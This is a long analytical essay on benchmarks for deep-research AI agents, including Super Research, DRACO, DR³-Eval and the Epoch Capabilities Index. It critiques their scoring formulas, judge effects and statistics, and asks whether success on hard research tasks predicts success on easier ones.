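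Twenty-six specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, wrote the rubrics with help from a language model. A task has 39.3 criteria on average, and about half of them check facts. The scoring formula resembles that of ResearchRubrics without partial credit, but the penalties can be much larger. Harmful medical content loses a report between 50 and 500 points, while the largest reward for a single criterion is 20. If a rubric's positive weights add up to 200, a report that earns 180 of them but loses 500 points for one dangerous recommendation has a total of −320, which the formula raises to zero. In ResearchRubrics, where no weight is below −5, the same mistake would lower the score by no more than missing one important point would.

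DRACO's absolute scores depend heavily on the judge. The table shows the results when three different models graded the same agents.

| System | Judge: Gemini 3 Pro | Judge: GPT-5.2 | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, running on Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.5% | 50.4% | 75.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 59.8% | 42.7% | 70.1% |
| Google's agent | 59.0% | 37.8% | 61.4% |
| OpenAI's agent, running on o3 | 52.1% | 31.7% | 49.4% |
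| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 46.7% | 31.9% | 58.7% |

The Gemini judge's scores for these systems varied little across repeated gradings, with standard deviations of 0.4 points or less, but changing the judge moved Perplexity's score by 25 points. A judge can therefore be consistent and still be much stricter or more lenient than another.

The leading systems kept the same order across judges, but those lower down did not, contrary to the team's report that the order was stable. OpenAI's agent beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 5.4 points with the Gemini judge and lost to it by 9.3 with the Claude judge. A preference for models from the judge's own developer would explain the change, but so could other differences between the judges.

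Steel.dev lists a DRACO score of 86.4% for an Anthropic model, but Anthropic ran the evaluation itself and used one of its own models as the judge. That score can't be compared directly with the 70.5% that Perplexity's agent got with a Gemini model as judge.

### Building the question from its documents

Xie and colleagues avoid some of these problems in DR³-Eval by fixing the set of documents before anyone writes a question. Student volunteers supplied the initial files, an average of 2.24 per task. Gemini 2.5 Pro read the files, proposed ten search terms, and sorted them into "signal" terms, which lead to the evidence, and "noise" terms, which lead to related but unhelpful pages.

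The team ran the searches, collected up to 100 results per term, and divided the pages into useful evidence, misleading pages and noise. People checked that the evidence pages contained everything needed for an answer. The team wrote the question only after this check, using the evidence pages and the signal terms. A valid question had to lead an agent to those terms without stating them.

Because the team knows which documents are necessary, it can measure something that Super Research can't:

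citation coverage = (necessary documents that the report cites) / (all necessary documents).

If a task needs four documents and the report cites three, the score is 75%. An experiment on 20 tasks supports the claim that the chosen pages are necessary. When the team removed those pages and left the rest, agents did about as well as they did with no web pages.

A closed collection also keeps the test the same over time. Two companies that run DR³-Eval a year apart give their agents identical pages. Super Research's test uses the live web, so an agent that takes it next year may find a new trial that overturns a fact in the graph, and could lose coverage for reporting the correct result.

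Xie and colleagues repeated some of the English tasks with live search, which helps check whether a few hundred stored pages can stand in for the web. The overall scores were almost the same: 48.3 and 48.0 for Qwen3-235B, and 57.1 and 57.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, larger changes in individual measures cancelled out in those averages. Qwen's citation coverage fell from 36.3% to 28.0% on the live web, while its instruction-following score rose by 5.6 points. Two models are too few to establish that the stored pages would rank a wide range of agents correctly.

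At its largest setting, DR³-Eval gives the agent an average of 465.5 web pages per task. That is not far below the 600 pages that Super Research's agents read while building the answer, but most of DR³-Eval's pages are included to distract the agent.

The drawback of this control is that each question must have one well-defined route to its answer. Xie and colleagues discarded 105 of 280 candidate tasks because those tasks allowed several plausible interpretations or had no unique solution within the collection. The discarded tasks include the kind of open dispute that Super Research sought out.

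## What do Super Research's scores show?

When *Super Research* came out in March 2026, Google's Gemini Deep Research had the highest overall score of the 12 systems, 28.62 out of 100. Qwen-2.5-72B had the lowest, 16.84.

Five of the systems are agents built for deep research. Two more, Kimi-k2 and Grok-4-1-fast, are general models that search with their built-in tools. The designers ran the other five models in one simple scaffold with a shared search engine.

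| System | Overall | Coverage | Conclusions stated | Consistency | Utility | Objectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 28.62 | 33.15 | 22.70 | 22.92 | 22.98 | 35.43 |
| Sonar Deep Research (Perplexity) | 27.04 | 28.26 | 16.67 | 16.89 | 26.50 | 36.50 |
| Kimi-k2 | 26.16 | 25.97 | 24.58 | 24.80 | 19.88 | 34.01 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 25.74 | 27.41 | 19.58 | 19.80 | 20.86 | 34.88 |
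| Grok-4-1-fast | 24.55 | 30.09 | 19.23 | 19.41 | 16.79 | 31.91 |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 22.57 | 24.21 | 15.45 | 15.81 | 16.55 | 33.73 |
| Claude-3.5-sonnet | 22.26 | 27.02 | 17.30 | 17.60 | 13.75 | 30.69 |
| MiniMax-m2.1 | 22.05 | 20.91 | 12.89 | 13.24 | 19.24 | 34.81 |
| o3 Deep Research (OpenAI) | 22.04 | 23.44 | 19.65 | 19.90 | 13.66 | 31.18 |
| o4-mini Deep Research (OpenAI) | 21.91 | 23.11 | 19.77 | 20.04 | 13.60 | 30.91 |
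| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.71 | 15.55 | 13.15 | 13.61 | 11.44 | 30.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 16.84 | 10.47 | 9.90 | 10.78 | 14.72 | 31.39 |

"Conclusions stated" is the percentage of the reference conclusions that appear in a system's reports, with or without support. It is one part of coverage and isn't counted separately in the overall score.

Most of these systems date from 2024 or 2025, and no results for newer ones seem to have appeared. Scores from other tests can't replace these missing results, because a long report's score depends heavily on the answer key. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also measures how much of a structured reference answer a report covers, using 144 tasks based on Wikipedia. The best system in that test, Claude Opus 5, scored 57.04%, while OpenAI's o3 agent scored 49.45% and Perplexity's agent 46.06%. On Super Research, the o3 agent's coverage was only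 23.44% and Perplexity's was 28.26%. The two agents also ranked in the opposite order, though their developers may have updated them between the two tests.

### Is reasoning the bottleneck?

Super Research concludes that agents are better at gathering information broadly than at reasoning about it. It calls logical consistency a "universal performance bottleneck" and suggests that agents mostly stop at "surface-level information aggregation". Gemini, for example, had the highest coverage but a consistency of only 22.92. Grok covered more of the reference answer than Kimi but scored 5.4 points lower on consistency.

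The designers' own tables support this reading less than it seems. Consistency is the lowest of the four main measures for only five of the 12 systems, while utility is the lowest for six. A bigger problem is that checking whether a report supports its conclusions adds almost nothing to counting them. Consistency is in effect the percentage of reference conclusions that a report both states and supports. The designers don't compare it with the percentage that a report simply states, but in their tables the two scores differ by only 0.18 to 0.88 points and rank all 12 systems in the same order.

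Agents may rarely state a conclusion without evidence, or the check may be too easy to pass, since it requires only one chain of support down to a single fact. Either way, the low scores mainly show that reports seldom contain the reference conclusions. Coverage already counts those conclusions, and weights them more than facts, so the overall score counts them twice.

In the published tables, every system's consistency score is slightly higher than its percentage of conclusions stated. This should never happen, because a report can't support a conclusion that it doesn't state. The designers may have averaged the two columns over the tasks in different ways. The differences are too small to affect the ranking, but the formula evidently doesn't fully describe how the designers calculated the scores.

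Every system's reports contained a larger share of the reference insights than of the reference facts. For Gemini, the shares were 38.56% and 27.94%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if agents only collected facts, but it doesn't prove that they reason well. An insight is usually a general statement, which an LLM judge can match to many different sentences, while a fact such as the fall in ulcer rates from 42% to 2.5% appears only in a report that mentions that particular trial.

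The top-level conclusions may be hard to match because they follow the reference pipeline's own line of argument. One conclusion in the project's sample report on gentler painkillers is that one group of these drugs has a future only as a rescue treatment for people with certain gene variants. A pharmacologist could write a sound report on the same drugs without reaching that conclusion. The judge would mark it as missing, just as it would for an agent that hadn't reasoned at all.

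Super Research also reports that systems with broader coverage tend to have higher consistency. The correlation, calculated from the paper's table, is 0.76. Without the two weakest systems it falls to 0.49, which could easily be chance with only ten systems left. Some correlation is also automatic, because the reference conclusions count toward both measures.

### Cautious summaries

Super Research's other main finding is that some agents write safe, general summaries that lack useful detail. It says OpenAI's two agents take a "defensive posture", combining high objectivity with the lowest utility, and it presents this as a trade-off between the two measures.

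Systems that score well on utility almost always score well on objectivity too, so the table shows no trade-off between them. The rank correlation between the two, calculated from the published averages, is 0.97. Of the 12 systems, OpenAI's agents rank ninth and tenth for objectivity and tenth and eleventh for utility, and Llama ranks last on both.

OpenAI's agents may still write reports that are too general, since their utility scores are low. But the designers' example of the problem isn't convincing. They describe an o3 report on whether microscopic vibrating sensors can stay accurate over time as safe but shallow, yet the passage they print mentions a device that held its frequency to within 14 parts per billion.

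A low utility score can also mean that the exam covers details that another researcher would have no reason to include. The sample report on painkillers estimates that preventing one hospital stay for small-bowel bleeding by prescribing premium drugs would cost about $2.75 million. The estimate is tagged as a "quiz fact", but the report introduces it with "Our analysis indicates", so it may not be on any web page that another agent could find.

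The exam scores seem to reflect the reports rather than lucky guesses. Many of the questions are multiple-choice or true-or-false, so guessing should earn a fair number of points. But no system scored above 26.5%, and Llama scored 11.4%, so the model that takes the exam probably doesn't guess much when a report lacks the answer.

### Puzzling objectivity scores

The designers describe objectivity scores above 30 as high and see in them "effective baseline safety". Their own worked example, the environmental scheme with reference levels of 6 and 5, suggests that such scores are very low. The designers don't calculate the lowest possible score for it, but their formula makes this easy. A report that supports neither side has an error of 6 + 5 = 11 and scores

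100 − 5 × 11 = 45.

No pair of ratings is further from the reference levels than this one, so no report can score below 45 on this item. Yet all 12 systems average below that minimum across the benchmark, between 30.25 and 36.50.

A very simple report would have outscored them all if the grader had rated its support for both sides of every dispute at 5 out of 10. No reference level is more than 5 away from that, so the combined error for the two sides would be at most 10 and the report would score at least 50.

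Most of the disputes must therefore have reference levels quite different from the example's, or the designers must have graded them differently. Many reports may never mention the dispute and so get 0 for both sides. If the reference levels were 7 and 7, such a report would score 30. This would also explain why the systems rank so similarly on objectivity and utility, since both scores would largely depend on whether a report mentions a particular point. The published averages can't confirm this explanation, but they are a poor basis for calling any system balanced or biased.

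### False statements and long reports

None of the four main measures directly penalises a false statement. An invented fact or a wrong date or figure lowers a report's score only if it leads to a wrong answer in the exam or distorts one of the chosen disputes.

Other tests handle false claims differently. *ReportBench* (2025) uses models with web access to check statements for which a report gives no source. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025), a FutureSearch test separate from the similarly named DeepResearch Bench, scores some lists by F1, which falls when an agent adds wrong items. Suppose two reports each contain 40 of 100 reference facts, and one also contains 40 false claims. Counting only the matches gives both reports 40%, while F1 gives the accurate report 57% and the other 44%.

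F1 works only if the reference list is complete, and a research graph can hardly be complete. For tasks without a complete list, Bosse and colleagues usually limit how many items an agent may submit. For example, an agent might be allowed to list 15 of a company's projects and get full marks if they include the three most prominent.

The formulas in Super Research have no such limit and don't adjust for length, so a longer report has more chances to match the graph. The designers' own reports are up to 50 pages long. An agent that condensed the same evidence into five pages would probably score lower on coverage and utility, although many readers would prefer the short version. A broad question needs a fairly long answer, so some reward for length is reasonable. But the scores don't show how much of Gemini's lead comes from better research and how much from writing more.

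The citation diagnostics can mislead too. Claude-3.5-sonnet had the lowest source dominance of the nine systems with figures, at 2.08, which normally indicates a healthy spread of citations. But it also had the highest narrative monopolization, with a single source typically appearing in 65% of a report's sections. Super Research explains that Claude found few sources and reused them throughout the text.

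### How far apart are the leaders?

The five highest overall scores lie between 24.55 and 28.62, a gap of 4.07 points. The designers give no margins of error and didn't calculate the saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues, which allows a rough check of the gap. The index's default setting reduces the 300 tasks to an effective sample of about 17, which gives the gap a standard error of 15 points and an index of 0.93, rated very high. If all 300 tasks are counted in full, the standard error is 3.6 points and the index drops to 0.28, rated low.

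Both figures are rough because the formula assumes that a system passes or fails each task. Pass/fail results averaging 28.62 would have a standard deviation of 45 points across tasks. Super Research gives partial scores, which probably vary much less. If their standard deviation were 15 points, the gap between two systems would have a standard error of about 1.2 points. Gemini would then be clearly ahead of Grok, which is in fifth place, but not of Perplexity's agent, which is 1.58 points behind Gemini.

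The designers could settle this from their own data with a method such as the bootstrap, which Akhtar and colleagues suggest for scores of this kind. Researchers draw many random samples of the tasks and see how much the averages change.

Gemini may also lead partly because a Gemini research agent helped draft the questions. Huang and colleagues had a similar concern about their own benchmark, for which Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the tasks and the criteria. They had a rival model, Kimi K2.6, build new versions, and compared four systems on ten of them. Claude Opus 5 stayed in first place, but its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6.

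Claude's average fell by more than 16 points, from 56.84% to 40.20%. Ten cases are too few to determine the size of the effect, but the drop suggests that the model used to create the answer key can affect scores as much as the agent being tested.

### How well does the grading work?

Super Research tested its grading method on 120 reports, ten from each system. For each report, a language model wrote one copy that left out one to three facts and another that added one to three new ones. A good measure should give the first copy a lower score than the original and the second a higher score. Scores on the graph-based measures moved in the right direction in 57.4–79.6% of cases, depending on the measure and the type of change. Scores from an ordinary LLM judge, which rated the reports from 0 to 10, did so in only 14.8–22.2% of cases.

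This comparison favours the graph. The new facts came from the research graph itself, so the test mostly shows whether the grader can find facts that were planted for it. The designers also counted it as a failure when a judge gave the same mark out of 10 twice, though two extra facts in a long report may not deserve a different mark.

The graph's results are also modest in themselves. Adding a missing fact from the graph should always raise coverage, so a perfect grader would get every addition right. The removals may explain part of the shortfall, because their instructions don't specify facts from the graph. But a score that fluctuated at random would move in the right direction about half the time, and with 120 reports, 57.4% isn't reliably better than that. Grading some unchanged reports twice would have shown how much scores fluctuate at random.

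The number of reports is uncertain. None of the four percentages corresponds to a whole number of reports out of 120, but all four do if the total is 54 or 108. The designers may have dropped some reports without mentioning it.

In a second test, *Super Research* graded 120 reports with three different models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B. Overall scores typically varied between models by 1.67% of the scale with the graph-based method and by 3.02% with the ordinary judge. The two methods differed most on objectivity, where the project page reports variation of 1.07% with the graph-based method and 7.48% with the ordinary judge. Coverage scores varied slightly less with the ordinary judge.

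This is evidence that the method depends less on the choice of grading model. But 1.67% of a 100-point scale is 1.67 points, which is more than the gap between any two adjacent systems in the top five. The ranking would still hold if a stricter model lowered every system's score equally, but Super Research doesn't report whether that happened.

Steady scores may still not measure quality, and neither test compares them with human opinion. Huang and colleagues made that comparison for their own benchmark. Three experts rated 72 reports, and the benchmark's overall score had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with their ratings. When the team instead counted the criteria each report met, the correlation was 0.60. Both scores used the same verdicts from the same judge, so the difference came from how the verdicts were combined. Nobody knows how closely scores from the formulas in Super Research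 would match expert ratings.

The team also compared the judge's verdicts with people's on 3,695 individual criteria and found a macro F1 of 0.89. In a similar check of Super Research, people would read a sample of reports and decide which facts and conclusions from the graph each report contains.

### What could a perfect report score?

Super Research takes Gemini's score as confirmation that its questions are "a largely unsolved frontier". That depends on how high a score is possible, and the paper gives no human score for comparison. If an excellent report would get 90, Gemini has reached about a third of the possible score. But experts would choose some different facts and draw some different conclusions, so their reports might score much lower. If they typically got 35, Gemini would already be at four-fifths of the expert level.

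Bosse and colleagues did estimate a maximum score for their test, which had 89 tasks with reference answers worked out by skilled people. Their "rough sense" was that a perfect agent would score around 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, because some tasks are subjective, some reference answers may be wrong, and language models do part of the scoring. They thought a smart generalist with plenty of time would also reach that level. The best agent they tested, based on o3, scored 0.51.

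One of their task types shows how a better answer can lose points. The agent estimates the probability that a claim is true, and its score is

1 − |agent's estimate − human estimate| / max(human estimate, 1 − human estimate).

If the human analysts put the probability at 80% but the evidence justifies 95%, an agent that answers 95% scores only 0.81. Super Research's objectivity score has the same weakness, because a report that weighs a dispute better than the reference does loses points for differing from it.

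The estimate of 0.8 is a judgment that nobody checked by having people do the tasks under test conditions, but it makes the scores easier to interpret. The agent that scored 0.51 reached about 64% of the estimated maximum. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from a year earlier, scored 0.27, so Bosse and colleagues estimated that agents had closed about 45% of the gap between it and a careful human researcher in that year. Their impression from reading the agents' records was that this figure somewhat exaggerates the progress.

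The estimate that 0.8 is attainable may not apply to the current version of the test, which has 169 tasks. On FutureSearch's June 2026 leaderboard, o3 scores 0.452, lower than in the original study, so the tasks or the set-up must have changed. The best system, Claude Opus 4.6, scores 0.553, and the next two are within 0.005 of it. If 0.8 is still attainable, scores have stagnated and a better agent could score clearly higher, but if the real maximum is close to 0.55, the test is saturated.

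The leaders on Super Research are also fairly close together, at about half that level, but there isn't even a rough estimate of the maximum achievable score. The designers could get one without hiring experts by running their research pipeline a second time on the same questions and grading the new reports against the original graphs. If those reports scored 80, the graphs would capture something that thorough research reliably finds. If they scored 40, much of the answer key would depend on choices the pipeline happened to make the first time, and a score of 28.62 would look much better.

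## Does success on the hardest tasks imply success on easier ones?

Few people need an answer that takes 600 web pages to research. For everyone else, a score on such a task is useful mainly if it predicts how well an agent handles ordinary research. *Super Research* claims that it does. It calls a model's proficiency on the benchmark "a powerful proxy for its general research competence" and says success suggests the robustness to handle "nearly any subordinate research task". The paper's introduction makes a stronger claim, which includes specialised tasks and adds "with high reliability".

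This proxy claim has two parts. The first is that an agent that succeeds on the hardest research tasks will also succeed on easier ones. The second is that this success indicates general research competence, which depends on whether gathering and combining evidence is the same thing as doing research.

Inferring success on easier tasks from success on the hardest ones requires three assumptions. The first is that research tasks can be ranked by difficulty. The second is that the ranking is roughly the same for every system, since otherwise one agent could fail a task that is easy for another. The third is that the hard tasks require the same skills as the easy ones. For example, a marathon runner can presumably run five kilometres, because every marathon includes that distance, but even a champion may be a mediocre sprinter, because sprinting requires different abilities.

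### Guttman scales

In the 1940s, the sociologist Louis Guttman described the pattern that the downward claim requires. On a Guttman scale, anyone who passes an item also passes every easier item. Suppose the town council from the earlier example gives four agents three tasks of increasing difficulty: find the price of an electric bus, list every grant the town could apply for, and write a report recommending whether to replace the fleet.

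| Agent | Price | List of grants | Recommendation | Fits the scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | fail | fail | yes |
| B | pass | pass | fail | yes |
| C | pass | pass | pass | yes |
| D | pass | fail | pass | no |

Agent D doesn't fit the scale because it wrote a sound recommendation but missed some of the grants. Three pass/fail tasks allow eight patterns of results, and only four fit the scale (the fourth is failing everything). With ten tasks, 11 of 1,024 patterns fit. If the scale were perfect, you could work out which tasks an agent passed from how many it passed. You can't do that here, because B and D both passed two tasks but not the same two.

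Hardly any real test forms a perfect Guttman scale, because luck affects most results. Item response theory, the branch of statistics used earlier to calculate how much can be learned from a task, allows for luck. It still assumes that the trait and the test items lie along a single continuum, according to Columbia University's *Item Response Theory*. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, every system is more likely to pass an easier item than a harder one but can fail either.

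Suppose an agent passes a hard task half the time and an easy one 90% of the time. If its results on the two tasks are independent, it will fail the easy task in 10% of the cases where it passes the hard one. These failures are compatible with a common order of difficulty, but whether the agent counts as highly reliable depends on what the user needs.

Researchers can separate bad luck from a genuine reversal by repeating the tasks, since an agent, unlike a person, can start the same task many times without remembering earlier attempts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement, explains that this lets researchers observe an AI system's probability of success and test assumptions about ordering directly. If agent D listed all the grants in 4 of 20 runs but wrote a sound recommendation in 16 of 20, luck would be a poor explanation for the difference.

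### Which research task is harder?

Super Research ranks benchmarks by how many steps and web pages their tasks take. Its own tasks clearly take the most of both, but the order of the other benchmarks depends on the measure. It puts the hardest level of GAIA at 10–40 steps and fewer than 20 pages, so those tasks can require more steps than DeepResearch Bench tasks but much less reading.

WideSearch requires less reading than DeepResearch Bench, yet in September 2025 even the best system rarely produced a perfect table. Strict scoring explains much of this, since one wrong cell makes the whole table fail. A Super Research report, by contrast, earns credit for whatever it gets right, and most false statements don't directly lower its score. An agent could therefore earn an excellent score on Super Research, the harder task, and still be unable to produce a complete list of concerts.

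Filling in a large table perfectly may itself be a hard task. If so, the number of pages and steps is a poor guide to difficulty, and no one can test the claim until someone defines which tasks count as "subordinate".

Which tasks are hardest also depends on the system. In the consulting tests described earlier, Claude did far better on tasks that reward extended reasoning than on those that demand a strict structure, while Gemini did well on the structured ones. The difference between models and people is more extreme. Most people find simple visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, and many models have shown the opposite pattern.

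Different models are more likely to find the same tasks hard when all the tasks are of one kind. In *RELIC* (2025), models had to decide whether a string of symbols followed a grammar supplied in the prompt. Most models found the same grammars and strings hard. The exceptions were two small models, GPT-4.1 mini and nano, which tended to say that a string followed the grammar whether it did or not. All the models fell to nearly chance accuracy as the grammars and strings grew. A shared order of difficulty is therefore plausible for research tasks that differ only in size, but less plausible for a mixture of tables, puzzles and reports.

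### Why one number predicts many scores

The best evidence that success on the hardest tasks implies success on easier ones is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of them, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

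This is why Epoch AI can merge many results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that the score of a model m on a benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is a slope that depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer looks for the values that best reproduce the known scores.

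The team had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. The missing scores matter little if enough models were tested on several of the same benchmarks, because those overlaps make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. According to Epoch AI, the published index drew on 41 benchmarks by June 2026. It uses an easier-to-read scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

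On the original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Here is what the formula predicts for them on two imaginary benchmarks.

| Model | Benchmark A (difficulty 1.5, slope 1) | Benchmark B (difficulty 2, slope 3) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 88% |

B is the harder benchmark by the index's definition, and GPT-4 scores much lower on it than on A. But GPT-5 scores higher on B than on A, because A has a shallow slope, meaning it mixes easy tasks with some extremely hard ones. So even if a single number described every model perfectly, a high score on a harder benchmark wouldn't guarantee an equally high score on an easier one. The benchmarks' order of difficulty would be the same for every model only if all the slopes were equal, as in the Rasch model.

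### How much the common factor explains

One number describes each model fairly well. On average, Ho and colleagues' predictions accounted for 71% of the variation in a benchmark's scores when the benchmark had more than 25 scores, and 81% when it had more than 40.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses similar data with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. The first component captured about half of the variation, and its main weights were all positive and of similar size, so it looks like general capability. The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Its weights were positive for benchmarks on which a model acts as an agent and negative for some tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, which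 is why the paper calls it "Claudiness".

These figures probably overstate how much the leading models have in common. Epoch AI notes that correlations look higher when the models are years apart, since a new model beats a very old one at almost everything. Buyers usually choose between models released within a few months of each other. The principal component analysis also filled in missing scores from the results of similar models, which may have made the pattern look stronger than it is.

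The twelve benchmarks that carry 80% of the weight in the index's first component also don't test web research. They cover subjects such as science questions, coding, mathematics and games. Super Research and DRBench Pro do test web research, and they ranked the OpenAI and Perplexity agents in opposite orders, although two agents are very little evidence.

A more basic problem is that a correlation shows whether two tests rank agents similarly, but an agent can rank first on both and still fail most of the easier tasks. If three agents score 60%, 70% and 80% on a hard test and 20%, 30% and 40% on a supposedly easier one, the tests rank them identically and the correlation is perfect, but you couldn't rely on any of them for the easier work.

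Epoch AI's analysis offers two explanations for why scores on different tasks rise together. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises all the scores. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and the scores rise together because developers pay to improve all of them. It is quite safe to infer success on easier research tasks from success on the hardest ones if the world is deep. If it is contingent, success on the hardest tasks is a good sign only if the developer has also trained the model for the easier ones. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

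### Failures on easy questions

Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested the relationship more directly in a 2024 *Nature* study. They gave several families of language models tasks such as addition and anagrams, at many levels of difficulty. Models usually did better on easier items, but they made mistakes at every level. Larger models solved harder items without first becoming reliable on the easy ones.

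*Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?* (2024) tested models on pairs of related questions in coding, mathematics and following instructions. In one pair, the harder question is how many pears George has if he has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas. Getting the answer, 290, requires calculating 45% of 200, which is the easier question, so a model that can answer the harder one should be able to answer both. In some pairs, GPT-4 solved the harder question but failed the easier one, which violates a Guttman scale.

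The models in both studies are now far out of date, but newer ones still make this kind of error. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to find words that satisfy spelling rules. More than 80% of people found words such as "data", "toon" and "papa", while the models missed them over 92% of the time, even though they clearly knew the words. What was hard for people only partly matched what was hard for models, which matters if people decide which research tasks are easy.

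Small changes to a task can also cause failures. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared ordinary accuracy with a stricter measure that counts a prompt as correct only if the model handles ten similar versions of it. On instructions about how many words to write, GPT-5's score fell from 96.0% to 88.0% and Qwen3-32B's from 83.1% to 40.0%.

If failures were random, a model with 96% accuracy would get all ten versions right only 66% of the time, and one with 83.1% accuracy would do so 16% of the time. Both models did better than that, so their failures must be concentrated in particular prompts. This is good for most users, but it also means that a model may keep failing on a simple request even when the user tries again.

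*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on a graduate economics exam, with and without a red herring added to the problems. The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average. On problems that a model solved at least half the time without it, the drop was 21.4 points. Some of this difference is arithmetic, since accuracy can't fall on a problem that the model never solves. But the larger figure is the relevant one for whether success on hard tasks implies success on easier ones, because it comes from problems that the models could normally solve. Web pages contain many red herrings, and an easy research question may lead to just as many of them as a hard one.

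The models also rated poorly which problems were easy for them. In a separate session, each model rated the problems for difficulty from 1 to 10. The ratings identified the very hardest problems, but below that level they barely tracked the model's own success. A user therefore can't rely on a model's ratings to decide which tasks are safe to hand over.

None of these experiments used long research tasks, in which an agent can search repeatedly and so has chances to correct itself that a model answering in one pass doesn't. The experiments refute the strict claim that passing a hard task guarantees passing every easier one. They don't refute the weaker claim that success on hard tasks makes success on easier ones much more likely, since GPT-5 still scored 88%.

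### A small agent with high research scores

A small model can roughly match a far larger one from the same generation on research benchmarks, which suggests that research scores don't simply reflect general capability. On December 1, 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, released DR-Tulu2-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. *DR Tulu 2* (Chen, Faria et al.) reports that the model averaged 49.3 on ten research benchmarks, within 0.9 points of Qwen3.5-397B, a general model nearly 100 times its size. The best earlier open research agent averaged 39.6.

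The team started with an ordinary small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good answers. Practising on the live web is slow and expensive, because one attempt can involve more than 100 searches. The team therefore built simulated search environments:

1. A research agent explores a collection of documents, starting from a seed such as a name or a user's question.
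2. It writes a training question from what it finds, along with a way of checking the answer.
3. The software predicts what an agent would search for and downloads the matching web pages once.
4. The model in training searches only this local collection.

In one comparison, training in simulation instead of on live search cut the cost of search from $4,548 to $17.52 and the average wait during an attempt from 186 seconds to 0.8. The skills carried over to the real web, where the model scored 27.5% before training, 35.4% after training on live search, and 38.2% after training in simulation.

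Training that concentrates on research can therefore make up for a roughly hundredfold difference in size, at least on these tests. The ten benchmarks don't measure general ability, and a model with 4 billion parameters almost certainly knows less than one with 397 billion and would do worse on many other tasks. Conversely, Epoch AI acknowledges that its general index may give a low score to a specialised model that is very capable in its field.

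This weakens the argument from the common factor. Benchmarks can predict one another well while developers are improving their models in general, then stop doing so once a developer trains for one of them. To score highly on Super Research, a developer could probably build practice tasks with long reports and large collections of sources. DR-Tulu2-4B's training already allowed up to 150 tool calls per attempt, which suggests that practice attempts can be nearly as long as those in the test.

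DR-Tulu2-4B matches the larger Qwen3.5 on average, but the two models may have quite different strengths. On BrowseComp, DR-Tulu2-4B scored 44.6%, while Qwen3.5 has scored as much as 78.6% with a scaffold that suits it. The larger model might do much better than the smaller one if both had the best scaffold available.

The same experiment also gives some support to the claim that success on harder tasks implies success on easier ones. The team trained the model on general web questions, then on science and finance, and its average kept rising, including on benchmarks outside those fields. Research tasks therefore seem to share skills that a model can learn in one field and use in another. Agents that had nearly saturated CORE-Bench also did well on similar tasks in new fields. But Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* reports that as few as 100 questions were enough to improve an agent on a new kind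 of research task, which suggests that its existing skills had not fully carried over. None of this is direct evidence about moving from harder tasks to easier ones, since the team didn't arrange its benchmarks by difficulty.

### Testing the downward claim

No system has yet succeeded on Super Research, so there are no cases for testing whether success there implies success on easier tasks. The best published score is 28.62 out of 100, and Super Research doesn't define what score would count as success. Low scores aren't evidence against the claim either, because an agent that fails to cover a 50-page answer key may still be good at simple tasks such as looking up a price.

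A fair test would give the same agents easy, medium and hard tasks on the same topics, preferably in nested sets. For the council, the easy task could be to find the price of one bus, the medium task to compare three models over ten years, and the hard task to make the full recommendation, which needs both earlier answers. Comparing scores from GAIA, DeepResearch Bench and Super Research wouldn't be enough, because those tests differ in format and scoring as well as difficulty.

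Researchers would have to rank the tasks by difficulty without using the tested agents' scores, perhaps by how long skilled people take. A ranking based on those scores would fit the agents' results partly because it was derived from them. Researchers would also need to set a pass mark for each task in advance, such as whether an expert would use the result without correcting it. If the mark were lenient for the reports and strict for the prices, agents would sometimes pass a harder task and fail an easier one for reasons unrelated to ability.

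The main result would be

violation rate = (families where the agent passes the hard task but fails an easier one) / (families where it passes the hard task).

Suppose an agent passes the hard task in 60 of 100 families but fails at least one of the two easier tasks in 12 of those 60, a violation rate of 20%. If repeated runs showed that it normally completes both easier tasks 95% of the time, luck would explain only about three of the 12 violations. The other nine would suggest weaknesses that the hard task doesn't reveal.

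Supporting a claim about "nearly any" easier task takes a lot of data. If an agent passed 30 hard tasks with no violations, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 hard passes with no violations. Super Research has 300 tasks, so an agent would have to pass all of them to reach that number.

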